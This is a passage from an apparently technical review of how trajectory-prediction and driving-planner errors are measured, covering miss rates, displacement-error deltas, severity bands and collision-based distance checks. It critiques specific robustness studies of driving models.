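The most common remedy is the *miss rate*, the share of cases in which none of a model's k predicted paths comes close enough to the path the road user actually took. The major benchmarks define "close enough" differently. *GC-GAT* (2025) describes the nuScenes rule, and Wilson and colleagues give the Argoverse 2 rule.

| Benchmark | Where it measures the error | Limit |
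|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | The worst point on the path | 2 m in any direction |
| Argoverse 2 | The last point, at 6 s | 2 m in any direction |
| Waymo | 3 s | 1 m lateral, 2 m longitudinal |
| Waymo | 5 s | 1.8 m lateral, 3.6 m longitudinal |
| Waymo | 8 s | 3 m lateral, 6 m longitudinal |

Lateral error is measured across the road user's direction of travel, and longitudinal error along it. Waymo applies its full limits on both errors to road users that start at more than 11 m/s (40 km/h) and halves them for those that start below 1.4 m/s (5 km/h), about walking speed. In between, the limits rise steadily with speed. A car that starts at 6.2 m/s gets three quarters of the full limits, so its forecast has to be within 0.75 m laterally and 1.5 m longitudinally at three seconds. Waymo's leaderboards are still open, although its *Challenges* states that the company is not holding formal competitions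 in 2026.

A fixed error limit becomes harder to meet as the forecast horizon grows. *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024) reports miss rates for both Argoverse datasets, the first with a three-second horizon and the second with a six-second one. A forecast whose error grows by 0.5 m per second would meet a 2 m limit on the first dataset, with an error of 1.5 m, but fail it on the second, with an error of 3 m.

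Waymo's limits allow for this and are stricter for sideways errors, which makes sense because a small sideways error can put a car in the wrong lane. If the errors in cases A to D were half as large, each forecast would end 1.8 m from the true position, and all four would pass a 2 m limit. Only case C, where the error is along the road, would pass Waymo's three-second limits. Case B, where the forecast drifts harmlessly away from the ego vehicle, would fail along with the dangerous case D.

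The limits for longer forecasts are loose. A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane can move 1 m sideways before it touches the line, and 1 m is also the limit at three seconds. At eight seconds the limit is 3 m, so a forecast that keeps the car in the middle of its lane still counts as correct if the car ends up 2.9 m to the side, entirely in the next lane.

The limits can also be too strict. Suppose the waiting van pulls out with an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and travels 9 m in three seconds. A forecast that it pulls out at 1.7 metres per second squared puts it 1.35 m short of its actual position. This counts as a miss, because the longitudinal limit is only 1 m for a van that started from rest. A forecast that the van will not move also counts as one miss, although only the first forecast would make the ego vehicle brake.

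Misses are too common for most of them to be dangerous. Wilson and colleagues report a 42% miss rate on Argoverse 2 for one of their baseline models when it predicts six paths. A miss rate limits how much small errors can obscure very large ones but, like ADE, it does not account for the ego vehicle's position.

### Scores by type of scene

Another remedy is to score different kinds of movement separately. Waymo ranks models by *soft mAP* (mean average precision), which uses the same limits to decide whether a path is correct. It considers paths in order of confidence, so a model loses points for ranking wrong paths above the right one. In the example of the drifting neighbour, five wrong paths rank above the correct one, so the precision is one in six, whereas minADE gave a perfect score. Waymo calculates soft mAP separately for eight shapes of path, including left turns, U-turns and standing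 still, and then averages the results so that straight driving doesn't dominate the score.

The choice of measure also affects how developers train their models. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) finds that earlier methods adapted their training either to distance measures such as minFDE or to measures such as mAP, which check whether a path falls within a window. A model may therefore rank higher partly because its training was adapted to the measure used for the ranking.

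In *Beyond ADE and FDE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose splitting results by whether a map is used, by the number of road users, and by whether the road is straight or curved. They tested AgentFormer on nuScenes with a three-second horizon and 20 paths per forecast. With a map, the ADE was 1.86 m overall, 1.82 m on straight roads and 2.26 m on curves. Their averages imply that only about 4% to 7% of the samples were on curves, so curves have very little effect on the overall figure. Without a map, the ADE on curves rose to 2.43 m.

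The framework includes a score for how much a model depends on the map:

MIE = (error without map − error with map) / √(error without map)

Liu and colleagues use the framework to argue that maps become critical in crowded scenes. The errors in metres give less support for this, because having a map reduced the FDE by 0.46 m in scenes with nine or more road users and by 0.48 m in scenes with only one. The error also fell as scenes became more crowded, from an ADE of 2.07 m with one road user to 1.82 m with nine or more, though a crowded scene leaves less room for error. The framework is useful for finding where a model predicts badly, but it still averages ADE and FDE within each category. Liu and colleagues illustrate the danger with two hand-picked scenes in which predicted paths led to collisions, but these can't show how often this happens.

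### How many scenes would be enough?

Suppose researchers have agreed on what counts as a dangerous failure, and a model has none in n test scenes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, they need this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 scenes without a failure. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 scenes, and a limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one scene fails, a limit of p takes about 4.7/p scenes, or roughly 4,700 for 0.1%.

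The scenes must also be independent and representative of the driving in question. Ten forecasts made in one second of an encounter with a van are closer to one test than to ten. If researchers choose scenes because they are difficult, they measure a failure rate for difficult scenes, and would need to know how often such scenes occur to work out a rate per kilometre.

By this standard, existing tests of interactions are small. AgentFormer failed in two of 41 pairs, a rate of 4.9%, but its true failure rate could be as high as about 15%. Even if a model had no failures in all 351 qualifying pairs in the nuScenes training and validation data, we could conclude only that its failure rate is below about 0.85%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about eight and a half times as many pairs, all unseen in training.

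## What does a change in displacement error show?

Researchers also use displacement error to measure how worse conditions affect a driving system. They run the system on the same recorded scenes twice, once with clean input and once with fog, camera noise or another disturbance, and report how much the error grows. Each scene is its own baseline, so hard scenes distort the comparison less than they distort an average. But the error can stay the same while the system's output changes completely, and an increase of a few centimetres can accompany a large rise in collisions.

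### Deltas, ratios and the distance between outputs

The *displacement error delta* is the difference between the two errors:

ΔADE = ADE(changed) − ADE(clean)

Both errors use the same ground truth, and ΔFDE is calculated the same way. If the ADE is 2.0 m on clean images and 2.3 m in fog, ΔADE is 0.3 m. Many papers instead give the ratio of the two errors (here 1.15) or the percentage increase (15%).

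People often confuse the delta with the distance between the two outputs, which doesn't involve the ground truth at all. Let sₜ be the distance at step t between the position predicted from clean input and the position predicted from changed input. The mean distance between outputs is

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T

The term "L2" is also confusing, because some papers use it for the distance between outputs and others use it for the error against the true path.

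The two quantities are related. At each step, the true position and the two predicted positions form a triangle, and no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. If dₜ is the clean error and d′ₜ the changed error, then

d′ₜ ≤ dₜ + sₜ, so d′ₜ − dₜ ≤ sₜ

Averaging over all the steps gives ΔADE ≤ S. The same argument with the clean and changed forecasts swapped gives −ΔADE ≤ S, and applying it to the third side gives an upper limit on S:

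|ΔADE| ≤ S ≤ ADE(clean) + ADE(changed)

The output therefore moved at least as far as the delta, but it may have moved further, even when the delta is small. Suppose a forecast is 1 m to the left of the truth at every point on clean images, and 1 m to the right in fog. The ADE is 1 m both times, so the delta is zero, although the forecast has moved 2 m.

The same thing can happen with the two cars in neighbouring lanes. A disturbance that changes the forecast from case B, where it drifts away from the ego vehicle, to case A, where it drifts into the ego vehicle's path, turns a harmless error into a phantom intrusion. Both deltas are zero, even though the two forecasts are 4.2 m apart on average and 7.2 m apart at the end.

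The distance between outputs also has a weakness, because it counts improvements as well as changes for the worse. If the clean forecast misses a turn and the foggy one happens to predict it, S is large even though the forecast got better.

### Alpamayo R1 with degraded cameras

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) measured both quantities for Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter vision-language-action model. The model outputs the ego vehicle's path as 64 points over 6.4 seconds, with a short written explanation such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking ahead". They ran it on 1,996 recorded clips, once with clean images and once under each of eight disturbances, which gave 15,968 pairs of clean and disturbed outputs. On clean images, the model's ADE was 2.00 m, compared with 6.32 m for continuing in a straight line at the same speed.

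| Disturbance | ADE delta | p-value | Pairs with outputs more than "5 m" apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level 10 | +0.01 m | 0.637 | 18.8% |
| Darkening | +0.05 m | 0.058 | 51.7% |
| Light fog | +0.06 m | 0.006 | 18.1% |
| Brightening | +0.06 m | 0.025 | 34.7% |
| Noise, level 30 | +0.07 m | 0.020 | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | +0.09 m | 0.001 | 47.3% |
| Noise, level 50 | +0.15 m | below 0.001 | 61.0% |
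| Noise, level 70 | +0.30 m | below 0.001 | 70.6% |

Darkening and light fog changed the displacement error by almost the same amount, but darkening pushed the output past the 5 m mark nearly three times as often. An engineer who looked only at the change in error would treat the two as equally mild.

The "5 m" needs care, though. *Lost in Fog* defines this distance as the norm of the difference between the two whole paths:

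L2 = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆₄²)

If all 64 points move by the same distance s, the L2 distance is √64 × s, or 8s. An L2 distance of 5 m therefore corresponds to about 0.6 m per point. If the gap between the paths instead grew steadily, it would reach about 1.1 m at the last point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe deviations above 5 m as "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds", but this doesn't follow from their definition.

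We can check this reading with the triangle inequality. The L2 distance averaged 4.1 m in the 10,525 pairs where the model's explanation stayed the same and 21.8 m in the 5,443 where it changed. The overall average was about 10.2 m. If this were the mean distance between matching points, it could not exceed the sum of the clean and disturbed ADEs, which is about 4.1 m. Dividing 10.2 m by 8 gives 1.3 m, which is within that limit.

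*Lost in Fog* proposes using a changed explanation as a warning sign. This alarm would have caught 65% of the cases above 5 m, with false alarms in 10% of the rest. It is a decent way to detect that the output has moved. But a move of 0.6 m per point may be harmless, or may even bring the plan closer to what the human driver did, so the 65% doesn't measure how often the alarm would detect danger.

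### What a 15% budget allows

A follow-up, *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), uses the same 15,968 pairs to set limits on image noise. The limit is the highest tested noise level at which the mean ADE stays below 1.15 times its clean value. For all clips together, this gives a limit of 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj then calculate separate limits for seven types of scene, which cover 1,558 of the clips:

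| Type of scene | Clips | Clean ADE | 15% of clean ADE | Noise limit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 1.31 m | 0.20 m | 50 | 10 to 70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 0.23 m | 70 | 30 to 70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 0.26 m | 50 | 30 to 70 |
| Nudging right | 7 | 1.94 m | 0.29 m | 30 | 30 to 70 |
| Junction | 344 | 2.12 m | 0.32 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 0.37 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |
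| Right turn | 40 | 3.11 m | 0.47 m | 70 | 50 to 70 |

They conclude that a single limit of 50 is too strict for four of the six types with at least 30 clips. They suggest this is because traffic lights and crossing traffic are high-contrast objects that remain visible through noise, while following a car requires continuous estimates of distance.

A simpler explanation is the budget itself. In metres, it allows more than twice as much extra error in right turns as in lane keeping, because the model was worse at right turns to begin with. In *Lost in Fog*, the largest rise in error under any disturbance was 0.36 m for stop-signal scenes, just within their budget of 0.37 m. For vehicle following it was 0.34 m, well over the budget of 0.26 m. If every type of scene had a budget of 0.30 m, both rises would exceed it, and stop-signal scenes would lose their advantage, at least for the disturbance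 that caused the largest rise. There's no obvious safety reason to allow more added error where a system is already less accurate.

For the 1,558 classified clips together, the mean ADE at noise level 70 was 2.214 m, 5 mm over the budget of 2.209 m, so level 70 failed and the overall limit became 50, the next level down. If the mean had been 6 mm lower, the overall limit would have been 70. No type of scene could then have had a looser limit, since 70 was the highest level tested, and lane keeping and vehicle following would have been the types that needed a stricter one. The uncertainty in the mean is much larger than 6 mm, as the 95% confidence interval at level 70 for all 1,996 clips runs from 2.21 to 2.40 m.

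Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that the difference between scenes persists with budgets of 10% and 20%. But at 20% the budget for the classified clips would be about 2.3 m, so level 70 would pass overall. The only remaining difference could be scenes that need a stricter limit than the average, which is the opposite of the main finding.

The confidence intervals support the same conclusion. Priyadershi and Frtunikj calculated them by resampling their clips 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and working out the limit each time. All seven intervals include both 50 and 70. The limit was 70 in only 56% of the resamples for stop signals and 58% for junctions. Setting separate limits for different kinds of driving is sensible, but these data don't establish which kinds need the stricter ones.

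### Six bands of severity

The second half of *When and How Severely* examines how far the output moves in the 5,443 pairs where the explanation changed. A statistical model that describes the L2 distances as a mixture of overlapping bell curves fitted best with six of them. Dividing each mean by 8 converts it to a typical distance per point:

| Band | Mean L2 distance | Typical distance per point | Share of pairs |
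|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 0.7 m | 35% |
| C1 | 16.0 m | 2.0 m | 31% |
| C2 | 29.4 m | 3.7 m | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 5.9 m | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 9.5 m | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 15.5 m | 1% |

So the outputs in the worst band were typically about 15 m apart, not 124 m. The fit gave six bands in all 20 restarts, but this doesn't show that there are six kinds of failure, because a smooth distribution with a long tail can also need several bell curves to describe it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat the bands as a summary of their data and make no claim about how the model reaches its decisions.

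They call C4 and C5 high-severity. Among pairs with a changed explanation, 11.8% fell into these two bands for stop signals, compared with 2.9% for lane keeping. Stop-signal scenes tolerated more noise by the 15% rule, but their share of severe failures was about four times as high. Among all disturbed pairs, including those where the explanation stayed the same, the shares are about 2.9% for stop signals and 0.8% for lane keeping, so the ratio hardly changes.

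The likely reason is that the model either stops at a signal or carries on, and switching between the two moves the planned path a long way along the road. A lane-keeping mistake moves it only a short way sideways, but that can be enough to cause a crash. A plan that ran a full lane width (3.7 m) to one side of the clean plan at every point would have an L2 distance of 29.6 m. That would put it in band C2, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj label "follow-adjustment", even though the car would be driving in the next lane. A plan that unnecessarily stopped at a green light could fall in C4 or C5 without endangering anyone, if nothing was close behind.

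Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they had no data on collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules, and that "high-severity" is only a proxy. Their four-to-one comparison therefore measures how far outputs moved. It still supports looking at the tail as well as the mean. Among pairs with a changed explanation, the strongest noise and brightening had similar mean L2 distances (23.3 and 21.0 m), but 7.5% of the noise pairs fell in the top two bands, compared with 4.9% of the brightening pairs.

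### Multiples and fixed cut-offs

Researchers who disturb a model's input on purpose, to find out how badly it can fail, often report the result as a multiple of the clean error. The multiple depends heavily on how good the model was at the start. The table compares four results, from Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, and Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*:

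| Study | Model and data | Clean ADE | Disturbed ADE | Delta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | AgentFormer, nuScenes | 1.83 m | 3.39 m | +1.56 m | 1.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 m | 8.15 m | +4.31 m | 2.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.00 m | 4.23 m | +3.23 m | 4.2 |
| Mohan and colleagues | Simple neural network, junctions in Ingolstadt | 0.053 m | 3.237 m | +3.18 m | 61 |

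The last two rows have nearly the same delta, but one ratio is almost 15 times the other. Mohan and colleagues' network predicts the ego vehicle's own path only 20 steps ahead, from precise measurements of its motion and surroundings, so its clean error is about 5 cm. Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio large and unstable. In one setting, three measurements of the clean FDE were 0.059, 0.060 and 0.085 m. With a disturbed FDE of 5.88 m, the ratio ranges from 69 to 100 depending on which measurement is used. The delta changes by less than 3 cm, so Mohan and colleagues' choice to report deltas is sensible.

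Li and colleagues found ratios of 1.9 to 4.2 across five settings. The setting with the lowest clean ADE had the highest ratio, although another had a larger delta. The ratios also reflect a fixed cut-off, because Li and colleagues counted a disturbance as successful when the ADE passed 7.5 m or the FDE passed 17.5 m on nuScenes, and 3.5 m or 7.5 m on Apolloscape, where the horizon is three seconds instead of six. In four of the five settings, the mean disturbed ADE was slightly above the cut-off, so a model with a low clean error almost inevitably gets a high ratio.

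A fixed cut-off avoids dividing by the clean error, but someone has to choose it. Li and colleagues tried ADE cut-offs from 4 to 8 m and FDE cut-offs from 17 to 21 m, and found that smaller disturbances were enough to reach the lower ones. Comparing cut-offs shows how much a success rate depends on the choice, but not which cut-off marks the start of danger. One of their models, Grip++, had a clean ADE of 4.34 m on nuScenes, so its average error would count as a failure at a 4 m cut-off even without a disturbance.

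All of these cut-offs would also miss the collision in case D, where the forecast fails to predict the neighbour's drift into the ego vehicle's lane. Its ADE of 2.1 m and FDE of 3.6 m are both well below the Apolloscape cut-offs for the same horizon. Zhang and colleagues' threshold of half a lane width, about 1.85 m on that road, is much closer to the size of error that is dangerous there.

Which of two models appears more fragile can depend on the measure. In Cao and colleagues' tests with maps, disturbance multiplied AgentFormer's ADE by 1.9 and Trajectron++'s by 1.7, so AgentFormer appears more fragile. But FDE rose by a factor of 1.5 for AgentFormer and 2.1 for Trajectron++. When Cao and colleagues weighted each error by how strongly the ego vehicle's plan depended on it, AgentFormer's ADE rose by a factor of only 1.5, from 1.38 to 2.05. This suggests that a good part of the extra error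 concerned road users who mattered little to the plan.

Cao and colleagues point out that a large average displacement error (ADE) does not by itself mean a collision, so they passed the disturbed forecasts to two planners in 150 scenes. When the planners followed a single six-second plan, one collided in 26 scenes and the other in 10. When they replanned every half second, the counts fell to 12 and 7. With the same kind of disturbance, there were fewer collisions when the car could correct its plan, and the change in displacement error for a single forecast cannot capture this difference. Cao and colleagues don't give matching counts for undisturbed forecasts, so it's unclear how many of the collisions the disturbance caused.

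### When the error goes down

The change in displacement error can be negative, sometimes by chance. In the Alpamayo R1 study, the mean error in right turns was lower with noise than without it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj attribute this to the small sample of 40 clips, which seems right, since there's no reason a noisy camera should help a car turn. Yet their strongest result for noise tolerance is also for right turns, where 97.5% of the random draws from these clips gave a limit of 70. Drawing repeatedly from the same 40 clips can't show whether those clips are unusual. The rise of 1.13 m for nudging right at noise level 70 may also be due to chance, since it comes from only seven clips.

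Larger samples don't remove the problem when the changes are small. *Lost in Fog* includes a second set of runs that compares the model with and without its written explanations. In the runs with explanations, the ADE fell by 4 cm, from 2.01 m on clean images to 1.97 m at noise level 30, whereas in the main results it rose by 7 cm. Changes this small shouldn't be used to judge safety, and neither should the centimetre-level gains that papers report between models.

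A negative delta can also reflect a real drop in error. *STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing prediction models, found that a model called ADAPT sometimes had a lower error on disturbed data. This may be because the disturbance also smoothed the recorded movements and made them easier to extrapolate.

Increases and decreases in error cancel out in the mean delta. If the error rises by 1 m in one scene and falls by 1 m in another, the mean is zero. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) therefore averages the absolute size of each change, which gives 1 m. This measures sensitivity better, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts got better or worse. Both measures miss a forecast that moves from 1 m left of the truth to 1 m right, because the error is still 1 m.

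Confidence intervals need to match the comparison too. At noise level 50, the interval for Alpamayo R1's mean ADE is 2.07 to 2.24 m, and the spread of the clean errors implies roughly 1.92 to 2.08 m for the clean mean. Most of the uncertainty in both intervals comes from some clips being harder than others, and this largely cancels when each clip is compared with itself. The paired test, which makes that comparison, gives a p-value of 4 in 10 million, so the noise almost certainly raised the error even though the two intervals overlap slightly. The rise of 15 cm may still have no bearing on safety.

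### Percentages and their baselines

A bad model can look robust because it has little accuracy to lose. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, trained models on Waymo scenes and tested them on the 15% that scored highest for safety relevance, which they had kept out of training. They compared these results with scores on ordinary scenes:

| Model | minFDE₆, ordinary scenes | minFDE₆, safety-relevant scenes | Change | Collision rate, ordinary to safety-relevant |
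|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 10.96 m | 11.29 m | +3% | 4.9% to 5.3% |
| AutoBot | 2.76 m | 3.35 m | +21% | 2.2% to 3.2% |

Ranking the models by percentage change would put the worst predictor, the naive model, first. This model has no map and no information about other road users. Its error rose by only 3% but was still more than three times AutoBot's. AutoBot's collision rate, the share of scenes where a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another road user's recorded path, rose by about 45%, the most of any model, but was still the lowest of the five.

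Unlike the deltas above, these percentages also compare different scenes, so they reflect both the model's weakness and the difficulty of the scenes. In another test by Navarro and colleagues, the held-out scenes had unfamiliar road layouts, yet the naive model's minFDE fell by 5%. Many of those roads were straight, which suits a model that can't use a map.

Displacement error and collision rate can move in opposite directions. In a third test, Navarro and colleagues removed road users that did not influence the ego vehicle from crowded scenes. The minFDE of MTR, another prediction model, rose by 21%, while its collision rate fell by 39%, presumably because there were fewer road users to hit.

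### The same rise with and without collisions

In *Hidden Hazards*, Guo and Song (2026) report changes in both displacement error and collisions. They selected nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist close to the human driver's path. They ran AutoVLA, a model that plans five seconds ahead, on clean and degraded camera images, and checked whether the planned path overlapped a road user's recorded position at the same time. The error is the mean distance between the planned path and the human driver's path at one, two and three seconds. In 688 scenes, AutoVLA's plans collided 16.1% of the time on clean images, and the human drivers' paths never did.

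| Condition | Change in error | Change in collision rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, run again | +0.01 m | −0.1 | −0.7 to +0.4 |
| Dirt on the lens, away from the hazard | +0.03 m | +0.7 | −0.9 to +2.5 |
| Moderate glare over the hazard | +0.05 m | +3.8 | +2.0 to +5.7 |
| Dirt on the lens, over the hazard | +0.08 m | +4.8 | +3.1 to +6.8 |
| Sudden glare on leaving a tunnel | +0.09 m | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.5 |
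| Rain | +0.10 m | +0.4 | −1.6 to +2.5 |
| Fog | +0.11 m | +4.1 | +1.9 to +6.2 |

AutoVLA's output is partly random, so the second clean run shows how much the results vary by chance. All the other changes in error are larger than this variation, but they don't correspond to the changes in collision rate. Rain increased the error more than dirt over the hazard did, but had no significant effect on the collision rate.

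Averaging explains part of this. With dirt over the hazard, 39 scenes had a collision only in the dirty run, and six had one only in the clean run. In over 90% of those 39 scenes, the plan went further than the clean plan, by about 5.4 m on average. Spread over all 688 scenes, that adds only about 0.3 m to the average distance travelled. The collision rate can hide changes in the same way. In rain, 30 scenes gained a collision and 27 lost one, so the model's behaviour changed in at least 57 scenes, although the net increase was only three.

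The comparison isn't entirely fair because displacement error here covers only the first three seconds, while the collision check covers all five. The other road users follow their recorded paths and can't get out of the way, so the collision rates are not predictions of real crashes.

The direction of the change matters as well. When dirt covered the hazard, AutoVLA's plans went 0.64 m further on average. Another model, Qwen-Drive, slowed down, and its plans were 1.10 m shorter. Its output changed more than AutoVLA's by this measure, but its collision rate rose by only 0.6 points, which is not significant. In fog, Qwen-Drive's plans went 0.23 m further than on clean images, and its collision rate rose by 8.7 points.

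For AutoVLA, moving the same patch of dirt from one side of the image to the hazard raised the error by a further 5 cm and the collision rate by about 4 percentage points. Guo and Song had to compare the plan with the position of the road user ahead to find the increase in collisions.

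## How close must a predicted path come before an error counts as dangerous?

Minimum predicted distance is the smallest gap between a road user's predicted path and the ego vehicle's path over the prediction horizon. Unlike displacement error, it depends on where the ego vehicle is. Whether an error counts as dangerous also depends on how researchers measure the gap and which limit they choose, and they often give little reason for the limit.

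### Calculating the distance

Call the road user's predicted position at step t p̂ₜ, and the ego vehicle's position at the same step eₜ. The simplest version takes the straight-line distance at each step and keeps the smallest:

D = the smallest value of |p̂ₜ − eₜ| over all steps t

These positions are usually the centres of the vehicles. Because cars are longer than they are wide, no single limit on the distance between centres can separate collisions from normal driving. Two cars 4.5 m long and 1.7 m wide touch when their centres are 1.7 m apart side by side, or 4.5 m apart nose to tail. Centres 3.7 m apart are therefore normal for cars side by side in lanes 3.7 m wide, but mean a collision if the cars are in the same lane, one behind the other.

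The alternative is to measure the distance between the vehicles' outlines. At each time step, the software places a rectangle of the right length and width at each vehicle's position, turns it to the vehicle's heading, and finds the shortest distance between the two rectangles. If they overlap, the distance is zero. If a forecast contains only positions, the direction from one point to the next gives a reasonable heading, except when the vehicle hardly moves.

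The formula compares positions at the same time. Some researchers instead ignore time and compare every point on one path with every point on the other. Suppose the ego vehicle will reach a junction in five seconds at 50 km/h, and another car will cross there in two seconds at 18 km/h. The paths cross, so this method gives a distance of zero, but at matching times the two centres never come closer than about 14 m. Ignoring time also gives a distance of zero for any car that the ego vehicle follows down the road, however far ahead it is. This method can help find pairs of road users worth examining, but it can't show whether they would collide.

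Researchers also have to decide which path to use for the ego vehicle. If they use the path the car actually drove, a forecast that missed a van pulling out can look harmless, because the driver braked and the recorded path stays clear of the van. The planned path can also hide an error if the planner already had the forecast, because it will have planned around any predicted intrusion. If that intrusion was a false prediction, the gap looks comfortable even though the car braked hard to create it. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by measuring against the ego vehicle's original plan, made when nothing disturbs the forecast.

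### The four cases again

In the running example, the ego vehicle has a neighbour slightly ahead in the right lane, with 2.0 m between their sides. The table gives the smallest gap between the two vehicles' outlines at the six forecast points, assuming the ego vehicle stays in its lane at a steady speed.

| Case | Smallest gap in the forecast | Smallest true gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m (overlap by 2.0 s) | 2.0 m | Phantom intrusion |
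| B | 2.6 m | 2.0 m | No intrusion |
| C | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | No intrusion |
| D | 2.0 m | 0 m (overlap by 2.0 s) | Missed intrusion |

In case A, the predicted gap shrinks by 0.6 m every half second. It reaches 0.2 m after 1.5 seconds, and the cars overlap at the next point. A test for overlap classifies all four cases correctly, which no rule based on ADE and FDE could do.

The forecast in case D, however, is exactly what a good model would predict for a car that goes straight, and its minimum predicted distance is a safe 2.0 m. The danger appears only when researchers compare this distance with the minimum distance for the path the neighbour took. They can do this afterwards with a recording, but the car can't do it while driving. A small minimum predicted distance can therefore warn of a possible collision, but a large one is only as reliable as the forecast.

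If the limit were 2.5 m instead of zero, case B would count as a missed intrusion, because the forecast gap is above the limit and the true gap is below it, even though nothing dangerous happens. Measuring between centres would cause a different mistake. At the end of forecast A, the centres are still 2.0 m apart because the neighbour is 2 m further ahead, so a limit of 1.7 m would miss an overlap of more than half a car's length.

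### Forecasts that cross the plan

Lou and colleagues built an early study around this distinction. They argue that a large ADE or FDE does not imply a threat. For example, if a system predicts that a parked car will move off, but the predicted path doesn't meet the ego vehicle's planned path, the error "poses no actual danger".

The first demonstration used a real test car driving past a parked one. In one run, the system wrongly predicted that the parked car would move away from the test car's path, so the error had no effect. In another, the predicted path met the test car's plan, and the planner braked suddenly. At a higher speed, the predicted path and the plan no longer met, and the threat disappeared.

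Lou and colleagues then disturbed a complete driving system on purpose in 100 nuScenes scenes, each with a parked car by the roadside. They used three measures:

- the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the ego vehicle's original plan
- the average distance between the ego vehicle's plans with and without the disturbance
- the collision rate, which is the share of predicted paths that overlap the original plan at any step

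With the strongest disturbance, the average distance was 4.7 m, the plan moved by 2.2 m and the collision rate was 63%. No parked car moved in any of these scenes, so the 63% counts phantom intrusions, not crashes. The researchers also selected and disturbed the scenes, so this isn't a rate for ordinary driving.

They also tested two prediction models separately, in a different experiment from the one that produced the 63%. The average distance fell from 6.3 m to 2.7 m for Trajectron++ and to 3.9 m for AgentFormer.

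The average distance is a poor substitute for the minimum. A predicted path can cut across the ego vehicle's plan and be far away for the rest of the horizon. Lou and colleagues' results suggest that this happens a lot:

| Condition | Average distance | Change in the plan | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker disturbance, with a filter for implausible headings | 6.03 m | 1.15 m | 25% |
| Weaker disturbance | 5.45 m | 1.51 m | 40% |
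| Strongest disturbance | 4.7 m | 2.2 m | 63% |

From the first row to the last, the average distance falls by about a fifth, while the collision rate rises two and a half times. Even where the average distance was 4.7 m, most of the predicted paths ran into the ego vehicle's plan.

Retraining the prediction model on disturbed data reduced the collision rate from 40% to 35%. Its mean final displacement error (FDE) on undisturbed scenes rose from 2.18 to 2.22 m, so a comparison based only on FDE would have favored the original model.

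### Collisions that the forecast misses

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) studied missed intrusions using 1,024 left turns from a driving simulator, in which 16 people turned in front of or behind an oncoming automated car. They treated the automated car as the ego vehicle. It always drove straight at a constant speed, so no evasive action masks the consequences of a bad forecast in its recorded path.

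Schumann and colleagues altered the turning cars' paths, both before and after the moment of the forecast, looking for changes that would cause a collision without changing the forecast much. They chose the moment of the forecast so that the ego vehicle could only just stop before the junction. Trajectron++ then produced 100 possible paths for the next 1.2 seconds. A collision here means the two cars' outlines overlap.

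With unaltered paths, the ADE was 0.115 m and 1.5% of the predicted paths collided with the ego vehicle. The altered paths gave these results:

| ADE | Altered paths that collide | Predicted paths that collide | Average acceleration before the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 m | 72.3% | 1.8% | 0.9 m/s² |
| 0.123 m | 72.3% | 1.8% | 0.8 m/s² |
| 0.562 m | 73.6% | 1.9% | 36 m/s² |
| 0.598 m | 74.1% | 2.0% | 40 m/s² |
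| 0.878 m | 70.9% | 2.0% | 38 m/s² |
| 0.933 m | 70.9% | 1.9% | 41 m/s² |

In the first two rows, the ADE is about the same as for unaltered paths, but nearly three quarters of the cars are on a collision course. If 1.8% of all predicted paths collide, at most 3.6% of scenes can have a collision in half or more of their paths. So in at least 68% of scenes, the cars are on a collision course even though most of the predicted paths do not collide.

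Across the full table, the share of collisions stays between 71% and 74% while the ADE varies almost ninefold, so the ADE seems to be no guide to how many collisions the forecasts missed. These rows are therefore not good evidence that a lower ADE goes with more hidden collisions. The last four rows are also unrealistic, since no ordinary car can accelerate at 36 metres per second squared.

Schumann and colleagues calculated the ADE by comparing the forecasts with the original recorded paths, not with the altered paths that led to the collisions. An ADE of 0.105 m therefore means that the forecast stayed close to what the driver had originally done. The error against the altered path may be considerably larger, and their tables don't include it. So the study doesn't establish that a forecast can be accurate to 10 cm and still miss a collision. The 72%, like Lou and colleagues' 63%, comes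 from cases built to be difficult.

Very large errors sometimes made predicted collisions less likely. When Schumann and colleagues looked for the changes that increased the ADE most, the ADE reached 4.0 m, but only 0.7% of predicted paths collided, about half the rate for unaltered paths. They suggest that a predicted turn can be so wide that it takes the car clear of the ego vehicle. These results also involved impossible accelerations, but the geometric explanation is plausible.

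### Limits in use

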